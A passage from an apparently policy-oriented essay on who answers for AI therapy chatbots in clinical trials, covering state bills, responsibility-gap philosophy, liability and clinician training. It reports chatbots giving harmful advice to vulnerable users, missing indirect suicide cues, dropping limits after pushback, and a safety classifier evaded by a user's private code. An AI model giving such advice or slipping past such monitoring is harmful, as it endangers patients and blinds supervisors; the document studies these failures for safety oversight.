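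Colorado's provision gives clinicians only limited protection. It appears in the consumer-protection part of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), the psychotherapy law described earlier, in a section that forbids presenting an AI system as a therapist. "Nothing in this section" makes a clinician liable for a developer's or deployer's defects, but another law still might. A licensing board could discipline the psychologist for poor supervision, and the woman could sue for negligence. The section also doesn't define "deployer". A hospital that runs the system might be one, and could then be held responsible for the same failures from which its psychologist is protected.

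A statute could combine parts of the Illinois and Rhode Island approaches. It could make the clinician answer to the participant for all care in the trial, as HB 5003 does, while leaving the developer to pay for harm caused by a defect in its design. The woman would have one person to turn to, and that clinician would not have to pay for the developer's defect. The next section discusses whether even this would give clinicians too much responsibility.

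### Residents, physician assistants and trainee therapists

Clinicians have long been responsible for care given by others. A resident, a doctor in specialty training, treats patients at night while the senior physician sleeps at home. A physician assistant may see patients whom the supervising physician never meets. A trainee therapist talks with clients alone, then discusses the sessions with a supervisor, often once a week and sometimes using a recording.

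The trainee therapist is the closest of the three to an AI therapy system. The supervisor is outside the room and learns afterwards what happened, but still answers for the treatment. If a trainee had given the woman the same diet advice, nobody would excuse the supervisor just for not having heard it. People would ask whether the trainee was ready for such a client, whether the supervisor had warned the trainee about eating disorders and how quickly the supervisor acted after finding out. The same questions are worth asking about the psychologist and the AI system. A clinician can therefore sensibly answer for a conversation that took place while the clinician was asleep.

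Supervising an AI system also differs from supervising physician assistants or residents in who can be disciplined. Physician assistants have licenses and residents usually have training licenses, so a board can discipline them as well as their supervisors. An AI system has no license, so only the humans around it can face professional discipline for its mistakes. Losing the exemption under HB 5003 partly substitutes for disciplining the system, because it stops the therapy.

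Human trainees also have duties. A resident who can't handle a case safely is supposed to call the senior physician, and one who doesn't has done something wrong. Supervisors rely heavily on this duty when they aren't watching. An AI system has no such duty, and it alerts the psychologist only if its developers built an alarm and the alarm detects the problem. An alarm designed to detect talk of suicide might well miss a problem that comes up in a conversation about breakfast.

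A therapist in training sees one client at a time and perhaps 15 in a week, but an AI system can talk with every participant in the trial at once. An instruction that produces bad diet advice for one woman may produce it for several others the same night. The FDA lists large enrollment, seriously ill participants and heavy workloads among the factors that make adequate supervision harder, and an AI trial can combine all three. The supervisor does have one advantage, which is that the system can leave a complete transcript, while a trainee's account of a session omits whatever the trainee didn't notice or chose not to mention.

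The most troublesome difference between supervising a trainee and overseeing an AI system may be the kind of errors each makes. Supervisors were once trainees and know roughly what beginners get wrong. They can also judge from a trainee's general ability, since a student who handles a bereaved client with skill is unlikely to recommend fasting to someone with anorexia. A language model might do both, so a psychologist who reads ten excellent transcripts learns less about the eleventh than a supervisor of humans would. A supervisor can correct a trainee by explaining the mistake, but the psychologist has to ask the sponsor to change the system, which may change its replies to everyone else and require the IRB's approval. In the meantime, the psychologist can take the affected participant off the system, because the ordinary rules allow an investigator to depart from the protocol to remove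 an immediate hazard.

The comparison supports making a clinician answer for the system's care, but not supervising the system the way clinicians supervise trainees. A weekly discussion may be enough for a conscientious student, but if the system were supervised that way, the woman would go without breakfast for several days before anyone noticed.

### When the supervisor is not the treating clinician

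The woman may already have a therapist, a clinical social worker who has treated her for years. This is likely under HB 5003, which allows AI only as a supplement to professional care. The psychologist then supervises a system that talks with someone else's patient, whom the psychologist may never have met.

E6(R3) separates the two roles fairly well. The responsible professional on the research team answers for trial-related care, and the social worker remains responsible for the woman's ordinary treatment. HB 5003, however, refers to "all care provided to research participants." Read literally, that phrase would make the psychologist responsible for the social worker's sessions and the woman's dental care too. Legislators presumably meant care that the research program provides, and adding those words would make the limit clear.

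Responsibility is harder to assign if the social worker also takes part in the research, for example by reviewing the system's weekly summaries, because HB 5003 would then give both clinicians ultimate responsibility. On the morning after the diet advice, each might assume that the other would call. The FDA guidance avoids this in ordinary trials by recommending one identifiable investigator with supervisory responsibility at each site, to whom any sub-investigators report. An AI trial needs to be equally clear about who is responsible for the system's conversations. The psychologist sees the transcript first, so the psychologist should make the call and then tell the social worker, who can decide whether the treatment plan has to change.

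That depends on the two clinicians being allowed to talk. Both E6(R3) and the FDA guidance recommend that the investigator tell the participant's primary physician about the trial if the participant agrees. Neither recommendation mentions a therapist, though a protocol could add one. The woman might refuse, perhaps because she is embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot. If she does, the psychologist cannot count on the social worker to notice that she has stopped eating, and must either watch her more closely or conclude that she should not be in the trial.

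The two may also disagree. The social worker, who knows the woman better, might want the system stopped because she now quotes it in every session. The psychologist, who knows the system better, might read the same transcripts and see nothing wrong. Since a pause usually does less harm than a mistake, the protocol should let either of them stop the conversations, provided that the woman keeps her other care, and require both to agree before the conversations resume.

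## Whether a clinician can fairly answer for an AI system's conduct

A psychologist who answers for everything a chatbot tells participants, including what it tells them at two in the morning, accepts a risk that many careful people would refuse. Supporters of the duty seldom spell out why a clinician should accept it, but their reasoning seems to run like this:

1. Researchers owe participants care from someone who can answer for it.
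2. An AI system cannot answer for care, because nobody can license it, discipline it or sue it.
3. A named clinician, who could lose a license or a lawsuit, has reason to be careful.
4. The clinician can know and control enough of what the system does to answer for it.
5. The clinician should therefore hold ultimate responsibility for the care.

The argument is incomplete because, even if every premise is true, someone other than the clinician, such as the company that built the system, might be just as able to answer for the care. The premises also differ considerably in strength, and the claim about knowledge and control is the weakest.

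### Why someone must answer, and who could

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives two senses in which we hold a person responsible for an action. In the first, the person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked. In the second, the person is a fair target for reactions such as resentment, gratitude, blame and praise. The woman with anorexia whom the system advised to skip breakfast could reasonably want to hold someone responsible in both senses, by asking why anyone thought the system was safe for her and by being angry with whoever decided that it was.

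People can use some treatments, such as painkillers from a supermarket, without a clinician who answers for the result. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compares a language model used without clinical oversight to an over-the-counter therapy, which regulators would check for things like the truth of its claims. That approach is a poor fit for a trial, though it may one day suit a well-tested chatbot. Trial participants use a system that nobody has yet shown to be safe, partly for the benefit of future patients, and the researchers who ask this of them owe them more than truthful claims about the system.

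Software can't answer for care, which is a reason to have some person or organization answer for it, but not a reason to choose the psychologist in particular. Delaware's House passed a bill under which an AI agent "may not be licensed" as a nurse or physician, with 38 votes in favor and three members absent, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Healthcare groups support bill that says AI is not a doctor* (2026). Opposing proposals would license the company that operates the software, and a company can lose a license, pay a fine and appear in court.

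The appeal to incentives is partly right, because a psychologist whose license is at stake will probably ask harder questions before the trial starts. But if the psychologist can't change the instruction that produced the diet advice, the threat of punishment won't improve it, and the company that could improve it has less to fear if someone else takes the blame. The psychologist may respond by stopping the system at every ambiguous message, or by declining to run the trial. Cautious psychologists, whom legislators should most want to attract, are the most likely to decline.

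### The responsibility gap

Matthias's main argument challenges the claim that clinicians know and control enough to answer for an AI system. He starts from the rule that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by describing how the machine will behave. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because users don't expect that.

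Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias describes an office elevator that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings while in use. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly blamed for what they do. He argues that society must either give them up, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

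The psychologist in the depression trial receives a kind of manual that gives the system's intended uses and safety test results, but no manual could list the replies a language model will write. Matthias's argument would succeed if the psychologist had to foresee a particular reply in order to answer for it.

Clinical responsibility has never required that much foresight, though. A physician who gives a trial drug can't tell which patient will develop a rash, but must still watch for rashes. Similarly, the psychologist can know that language models sometimes give bad diet advice without knowing that this one will give it to this woman tonight. That knowledge is enough to create a duty to screen for eating disorders and to check on people afterward, but not to make the psychologist blameworthy for the reply itself.

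The comparison with a drug works only if the system stays the same. Matthias's elevator keeps learning while people ride in it, but researchers can fix the version of a language model for the length of a trial, so the safety tests still apply to the system participants use. If the company updates the model halfway through and doesn't tell the psychologist, the test results may no longer apply, and most of Matthias's argument holds again.

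Matthias considered having a human expert check the machine and take responsibility for it. His case was a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of biopsied cells in places without an experienced pathologist. He dismissed the idea in a footnote, because if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. This is a good objection to supervision in ordinary use, but a weak one in a trial. Researchers can give 100 participants a degree of supervision that would be absurd for 100,000 customers, and they have a special reason to do so while they are still learning whether the machine works. The objection is strong again once the trial ends and someone proposes keeping the clinician's duties for everyone.

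### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish noticed that people usually find someone to blame, often the wrong person, whereas Matthias feared they would find nobody. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

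Her main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the control room's design, or to the managers who had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

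A supervising clinician could end up in much the same position. Suppose the psychologist sees a daily dashboard of mood scores and suicide alerts, and it looks normal the morning after the diet advice. Suppose also that the company had received complaints about diet advice at another hospital and hadn't passed them on. An inquiry that asked only why the psychologist failed to act would repeat the mistake Elish describes.

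*Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) reviews bills that state legislators introduced between January 2022 and May 2025. One of them, North Carolina's House Bill 934, would have created a moral crumple zone by statute, immunizing AI developers entirely and leaving clinicians alone with the liability. Shumate and colleagues object that mental health clinicians may lack the technical expertise to foresee or prevent an AI failure, including one introduced by an automatic software update.

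Elish doesn't claim that the people in the crumple zone are innocent. The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the psychologist who left eating disorders out of the screening interview made a mistake. She objects to how much of the blame such people receive, because a mistake by the person nearest to the accident draws attention away from people who had as much control or more.

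Whether a clinician can fairly answer for an AI system's conduct depends on the clinician's job. A psychologist who leads the trial can fairly carry this duty because they can usually help write the protocol, choose who covers nights and refuse to start until the company answers questions. That is far more power than a reactor operator has over the design of a control room. A social worker who only conducts intake interviews has almost none of this power and can't fairly carry the duty, yet a literal reading of HB 5003 would make them ultimately responsible too.

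### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, writing in 2018 about autonomous weapons, offered a way to keep humans responsible for machines whose individual actions nobody foresees. Like Matthias, they drew on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who connect responsibility with control. They proposed two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control":

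- **Tracking.** The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

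Tracking depends on how the system behaves, so the condition can be met while the psychologist is asleep. In the woman's case, the relevant reason is that nobody should encourage a person with anorexia to eat less, and the relevant fact is her history. The system didn't have her history because nobody had asked her about it. If the researchers had entered it and the system had still suggested skipping breakfast, the system would have failed to respond to the reason. That would be a worse fault, because better screening would not fix it. A psychologist who watched every line of the conversation but could not stop it would not be in control.

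The condition doesn't specify whose reasons should count. A company may want people to return to the app every night, while a psychologist may want them to need it less. A system could respond perfectly to the company's reasons and still provide bad therapy. In a trial, the protocol should therefore put the clinical reasons first, and the safety tests should check that the system follows them when they conflict with the company's.

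A trial always has a named clinician, but tracing also requires the psychologist to understand the system's likely failures and accept the role knowingly. The necessary understanding may be split between the company's engineer, who knows the model, and the psychologist, who knows anorexia. The psychologist can meet the condition only if the company discloses the failures it knows about and the psychologist learns enough to see which of them would be dangerous for these participants.

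On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a psychologist can fairly answer for an AI system's care if they have the right information and real authority over the trial, and if the system responds to clinical reasons. Without these conditions, the psychologist is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. The account requires *at least* one responsible human, so it does not justify the company in leaving all the responsibility to the clinician.

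### Malpractice and product liability

If the woman sued, her lawyer would probably bring a malpractice claim against the psychologist and a product liability claim against the company. The malpractice claim would probably depend on the screening interview, which left out eating disorders. For the product liability claim, she would have to show that the system had an unsafe design or came without an adequate warning. Depending on the state and the kind of defect, she might not have to prove that the company was careless.

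The second claim may fail at the start if the court decides that the system isn't a product. Shumate and colleagues found that most states had not clarified whether courts should treat mental health AI as a product, a clinical tool or a service subject to a professional standard of care. Recent lawsuits haven't resolved the question. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that in January 2026, families in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas settled five suits alleging that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises. The families claimed that the chatbots were designed without procedures for escalating a crisis and with features that encouraged emotional dependence. The settlements created no precedent, and these were consumer chatbots with no supervising clinician for the companies to blame.

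In a trial, the company would have a psychologist to warn, so it might invoke a rule from drug cases, in which a manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescriber. If a court extended the rule to therapy software, a company that had told the psychologist about occasional bad diet advice could defeat a participant's claim that it failed to warn her. The psychologist would then have to explain what they did with the warning. That seems fair if the warning was specific enough to act on, but a general notice that "the system may make mistakes" shouldn't count.

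Suppose the woman's losses come to $200,000, and a jury assigns 30 percent of the fault to the psychologist and 70 percent to the company. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the psychologist owes $60,000 and the company $140,000. If the state had immunized the company, as the North Carolina bill proposed for developers, either the woman or the psychologist would bear the $140,000, depending on how the state treats an immune party's share.

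Legislators have proposed different ways of dividing such losses. A Missouri bill would have placed responsibility on the owner or user who directed the AI. Bills in New York and Rhode Island would have imposed strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, in certain circumstances. One Rhode Island bill would have let defendants avoid it by showing that the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same work. Shumate and colleagues identified 143 relevant bills, but only 16 dealt with malpractice or liability, and one of those had become law. The law firm Manatt's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* (2026) reported growing interest in liability but no proposals that had passed.

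The Colorado law discussed earlier, which protects clinicians, also places developers' and deployers' liability for defects in their systems under consumer protection law, according to the text published by the Colorado General Assembly. This gives an injured client a way to seek redress. But consumer protection law deals largely with deceptive and unfair business practices, so it may not cover bad diet advice from an honestly advertised chatbot well.

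### Sharing responsibility with the developer

Shumate and colleagues would divide duties among AI developers, the organizations that deploy AI, clinicians and licensing boards, according to the risk. They particularly oppose making clinicians validate an algorithm at the point of care. In the depression trial, the company would have to test the model for dangerous advice, disclose what it found and announce updates. The hospital would have to pay for night cover. The psychologist would decide who may enroll and what to do when something goes wrong.

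Sharing responsibility fits the facts better than placing it all on one person, because each party answers for what it can change. The usual objection is that this lets everyone blame someone else. That is a serious concern for the woman, who can't be expected to work out whether her injury came from the model, the instructions or the screening. The division suggested earlier answers that objection by making the psychologist the one person she turns to, while the company remains liable for its design.

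The *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*, a model bill, moves in the opposite direction. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), through which state legislators develop such bills, approved it at its 2026 annual meeting. The bill would make a supplier of a mental health chatbot liable for harm to a user only if the supplier acted with gross negligence or willful or wanton disregard for safety. A supplier that registered with the state and followed its own filed policy would have a complete defense against claims about the chatbot's design or output, except in cases of fraud, gross negligence or willful misconduct.

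The bill covers companies that supply chatbots to consumers in the ordinary course of business, so it might not apply to a company that only sponsors trials. If it did, the psychologist would be liable for ordinary carelessness but the company that built the system would not, even though the company was better placed to prevent a design fault.

### Licensing the company instead

ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a separate draft, would address the gap in the argument for clinician responsibility by putting the company in the clinician's place. It would create a new kind of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The company would hold the license rather than the AI system, because the definition requires "a corporate or legal entity". A company could obtain a license to offer only therapy, coaching or monitoring, without making diagnoses. Depending on the level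 of autonomy, its system would work either under a licensed human who could intervene or without human supervision of individual cases.

Several provisions would make the company answer much as a clinician does:

- The company would have to meet the standard of a reasonable and prudent human provider in the same or a similar specialty.
- A provider–patient relationship would arise when a patient reasonably relied on the service, and with it professional duties and civil liability.
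- The company would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, for which the draft suggests $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total, and a bond of at least $50,000.
- The state could fine the company or suspend or revoke its license.

New companies would normally start with at least two years in a "sandbox", a period of provisional operation under state supervision. The regulator could limit the number of patients or require physicians to review a set number of interactions. The company would also need IRB approval if its data collection counted as research on people. A trial could therefore run with the company as the provider and, if the regulator agreed, without a clinician who answered for each participant's care.

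For the woman, this would be better than a law that shields the developer. She could sue a company with insurance and compare the system's advice with what a prudent therapist would have told her. But the draft caps damages for non-economic losses, such as pain and distress, for companies in the sandbox that substantially complied with the Act, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. Bad therapy often causes this kind of harm. The cap would apply while the system was least proven, and a patient with no lost wages and modest medical bills might recover very little.

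The draft also leaves unclear who would telephone the woman in the morning. Each company with a supervised or autonomous service would have to appoint a physician as medical director to oversee safety and escalation. The appointment alone would not count as practicing medicine in individual encounters or make the director liable for the system's outputs. The company would answer in court, but no particular person would have to know the woman's case. This loss is the best reason to keep a clinician's duty during trials, even in a state that licensed the company.

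The licensing process could also expose patients to a system that no official had judged safe. If the regulator missed its deadline, usually 90 days after the application was complete, the company would receive a provisional license for up to 90 days on its own sworn statement that it met the requirements.

The proposal remains a draft at ALEC and is not among the 74 model policies that ALEC approved at the 2026 meeting. The Cicero Institute, the think tank promoting the idea, published a second version on August 17 under a slightly different title. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026) treats provider shortages as a harm that is already happening and argues that people will use medical AI whether or not legislators create a lawful route for it. It defends the cap on damages as a way to encourage companies to enter the market.

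Iowa House lawmakers advanced a bill based on this model in March 2026, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for a group of independent physicians, objected that a person trained in health care should serve as a safety check while AI models are so new. Researchers interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, prefer a federal office that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. Hospitals could then use certification to judge whether a system was good enough to use, but someone would still have to answer to the patients it harmed.

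### When the clinician does everything the protocol asks

In another hypothetical case, the participant has no history of violence. The psychologist has studied the system, screened him properly, tested the system on hundreds of difficult conversations and arranged for a colleague to be on call all night. The participant writes about a brother who bullied him when they were children. The system replies that he has waited long enough to be heard and that tonight would be a good time to tell his brother so. Nothing like this came up in testing, and no alarm goes off because he has mentioned neither suicide nor violence. He drives to his brother's home, they argue on the stairs, and the participant falls and breaks his wrist.

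The psychologist hasn't done anything wrong, and it would be unjust to punish them. Whether they are still responsible depends on what "responsible" means. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four things that people can lose when AI systems act: someone to blame, someone who can explain their own conduct to those affected, someone who can account for it to public institutions, and someone who works to prevent the harm. There may be nobody to blame here, but the psychologist can still tell the man why they considered the system safe, report the event to the IRB, arrange his treatment and pause the system for other participants. They can't fully explain why the model produced that reply, and perhaps the company can't either, but they can insist that the company investigate.

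HB 5003 doesn't specify whether ultimate clinical responsibility means performing these tasks, which would be fair, or taking the blame for every bad result, which would be unfair. Legislators could clarify this by adding that a clinician who acted with reasonable care cannot be disciplined merely because the system caused harm.

The man would still have a broken wrist and a medical bill. His malpractice claim would fail unless the psychologist had been careless, and a product claim would require proof of a defect. Matthias points out that society often spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. A sponsor could do the same by promising to pay for injuries the system causes, regardless of fault. Federal rules on consent require researchers to tell participants in studies of more than minimal risk whether compensation is available, but they don't require anyone to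 offer it. An IRB could make that promise a condition of approval, which would protect the man without blaming a psychologist who did nothing wrong.

If the system urges a second participant into a midnight confrontation a week after the first injury is known, and the psychologist has neither paused it nor warned anyone, they can no longer claim that the reply was unforeseeable. Following the protocol is not always a defense either. If the psychologist wrote the protocol and left out an obvious danger, they are responsible for the omission even if they followed the rest faithfully.

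## Training clinicians in a system's limits

A psychologist can fairly be held responsible for the care an AI system provides only if they know how the system tends to fail. HB 5003 requires training meant to give them this knowledge.

A general course on AI teaches that language models invent facts, agree too readily with users and sound just as confident when they are wrong. Almost every model has these flaws, so knowing about them doesn't help the psychologist much in deciding which of last night's conversations to read first. Training on the specific system might teach that this version gave unsafe advice about food in 8 of 100 test conversations, usually when the person hadn't mentioned a diagnosis, and that its alarm doesn't cover eating disorders. With that information, the psychologist could have added a question about eating disorders to the screening interview before the woman with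 anorexia enrolled.

The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly refers to "systems" in the plural, so the training should also cover any AI software that monitors for crises. But the clinician only has to "receive" the training, so someone who remembered none of it would still have complied. The bill also doesn't specify who should provide the training. The company knows the model best but has a reason to present it favorably. The best teaching material would be the conversations that went badly in the safety tests the bill requires. An IRB could require the company to provide all of them in full, because a summary might leave out the worst ones.

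### What therapists say they lack

Most therapists would start this training with little preparation. For *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 766 professionals in 30 countries between January and March 2026. About 55 percent had deliberately used generative AI in their practice, but 81 percent had received no professional training on AI in the previous 12 months. Of those who had used it, 42 percent used it to help plan treatment. More than half of the respondents worked in Germany, and the researchers recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, so the figures may not hold for American clinicians who join AI trials.

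*Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) analyzes comments left by 354 of these respondents. Many admitted that they barely knew the tools, and some had not thought about the subject at any length before taking the survey. They asked for education about safe and ethical use in psychotherapy rather than general digital skills. This supports the bill's choice of specific training, although the respondents were mostly thinking about tools for their own use.

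Supervising a system that talks to participants is different from using AI for one's own work. Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 US therapists for *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*. The therapists trusted AI mainly when they could write the prompts, review the output and delete what they disliked. One trusted the tool because she trusted herself "to be a good prompter". A supervising psychologist often has none of these controls, since the participant writes the prompts and reads the reply first. Experience using ChatGPT for their own work may therefore increase psychologists' confidence in supervising such a system more than their skill at it.

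### Known failures and how often they occur

To judge a reply, the psychologist needs to know which people the system was tested on. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that the same kind of request could be relatively safe for a simulated user with one vulnerability and harmful for a simulated user with another. A strict daily plan, for instance, might help a man with depression but harm a woman with anorexia. A good overall score therefore doesn't show that a system is safe for the people in a particular trial.

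Developers test for mishandled suicide risk more than for any other failure, but many tests use explicit statements. *TherapyProbe* (2026) examined three mental health chatbots that had passed tests of direct crisis messages. All three failed when a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. The most common problem in the study was that a chatbot kept reflecting the user's feelings back without ever helping them see the situation differently.

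*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such failures occur in 18 general chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, a language model played the teenagers, and another model graded the conversations. When indirect signs of suicide risk came up, the chatbots failed to respond adequately 52 percent of the time. For self-harm, the figure was close to 75 percent. These were general products and simulated adolescents, so the psychologist shouldn't expect the same rates in a trial of a therapy system for adults. But the psychologist should ask the company for the same kind of figure, the failure rate among conversations where the risk was present, because a rate across all conversations can hide these failures. If 1 in 100 conversations involves suicide risk and the system misses half of those, the company can truthfully report that the system handled 99.5 percent of all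 conversations safely.

AI therapy systems can also validate a patient's delusions or fail to de-escalate suicide risk. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, found both problems in 369 simulated therapy sessions, in which six AI agents treated 15 imaginary patients with alcohol problems. They judged responses to a crisis by four steps: assess the danger, de-escalate, recommend emergency services and ask for a human. A psychologist could check transcripts for the same steps, since a reply that gives a hotline number may still have skipped the assessment.

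Steenstra and colleagues also point out that painful feelings can be a necessary part of therapy. A participant who ends a session in tears after talking about her father's death has not necessarily been harmed, and a psychologist who stopped the system whenever someone became upset would interrupt some useful sessions. This is one reason to make the supervisor a clinician, who already knows how to distinguish therapeutic distress from harm in human therapy.

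Giving medical advice is another known failure. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff in the Therabot trial corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so a supervisor could have read many good replies before finding a bad one. Mock and colleagues found that failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when a simulated teenager pushed back after a chatbot had set a limit. A psychologist who knew this would read past a correct refusal to check whether the chatbot kept to it after the user's next message.

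The last common failure is that the system loses track of what happened earlier, and giving it a memory doesn't solve this. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated long relationships between users, based on real chat histories from 22 people, and an assistant that stored information about them. Halfway through 60 sessions, they inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Afterwards the assistant often recommended next steps before the user was ready, especially when recovery had stalled. It rarely gave plainly unproductive advice, but it frequently omitted things clinicians would expect, such as following up on the crisis.

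That kind of omission is hard to catch. The psychologist could read Thursday's transcript, find every sentence sensible, and not notice that the system never mentioned the suicidal thoughts the participant had disclosed on Monday. Training on single replies won't prepare anyone for this, so some of the practice material has to be several weeks of conversation with the same person.

### What automatic alerts miss

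Supervisors cannot read every conversation, so many will depend on software that flags dangerous ones, and they need to know what it misses. The best evidence from real use comes from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 20,000 conversations with the therapy app Ash. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

Ash has a classifier that checks users' messages for suicide and self-harm risk, separately from the model that writes the replies. The researchers had another language model search the conversations for the same risks. It flagged 800, of which the classifier had already flagged 456. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Even if all 456 were real risks, the classifier missed about 15 percent of the real cases among the 800.

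The chatbot gave the user crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed. But a supervising psychologist who heard about participants only through the classifier would not have learned about any of the 80. One user had taught Ash a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colors for the level of danger. Later messages written only in the code did not trigger the classifier, although Ash understood them. A psychologist who read only the latest transcript would probably have missed their meaning too.

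The audit covered only suicide and self-harm, but *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) gives separate results for eight kinds of crisis. The filter caught 96.7 percent of suicide cases and 96.2 percent of psychosis cases but only 91.7 percent of eating disorder cases, its lowest rate. It missed ten eating disorder cases and four suicide cases. The eating disorder figure matters most for the woman with anorexia, and an average over all eight kinds would hide it.

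The psychologist also has to know how many alerts will be false. The same filter wrongly flagged about 2.2 percent of the cases that did not involve suicide. If it performed equally well on 10,000 conversations, 1 percent of which involved real risk, it would catch about 97 of the 100 genuine cases and raise about 218 false alarms. Fewer than a third of its alerts would be genuine. If 5 percent involved real risk, as might happen in a trial for severe depression, about 70 percent of its alerts would be genuine. A psychologist who doesn't expect this many false alarms may see two in a row and wrongly conclude that the filter is broken, or stop taking its alerts seriously.

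### The Qazi experiment

Training clinicians in a system's limits assumes that those who know about its failures will notice them. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested a version of that assumption with 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

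The researchers gave each physician six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to 22 of the physicians, a randomly chosen half, and none in those offered to the rest. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

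Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The scoring plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final choice and sensible next steps.

| | Advice without planted errors | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
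| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The main difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 8.3 to 19.7 points. The averages also include the three cases in which neither group received planted errors. If the errors did damage only in the cases where they appeared, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the result to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Twenty hours of general instruction did not stop physicians from being misled. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the instruction helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

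The study also did not test the kind of training that HB 5003 requires. The physicians had learned that language models make mistakes, but apparently not which mistakes to expect from this one. They were also diagnosing written cases, while a supervising psychologist reads conversations and may have more time. But the physicians worked on only six cases, and half of the altered advice was wrong, so they had more reason to become suspicious than a psychologist who reads hundreds of sound replies before a bad one.

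A trained clinician can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians took part to completion. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 percent, against 42.6 percent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have ignored some of its good answers or made them worse. Training clinicians only to be suspicious could make this more common. In the depression trial, a psychologist who distrusted everything might interrupt a conversation that was helping.

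### Practice on planted errors

Case-specific warnings seem to help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on evaluations by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial tested the cues together, so their separate effects are unknown.

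The display gave physicians the kind of information that system-specific training should provide, when they needed it. A trial could show similar ratings beside each transcript. The psychologist would still have to know what the raters miss, because showing a green light beside advice to skip breakfast would be worse than showing no rating.

Training can also include practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built application. For the depression trial, the trainer could take 40 conversations from the safety tests, ten of which contain a dangerous reply, and ask the psychologist to mark every reply that calls for action. If the psychologist finds seven of the ten and also marks six harmless conversations, the trainer can go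 through the three misses and six false alarms, then test again with new material.

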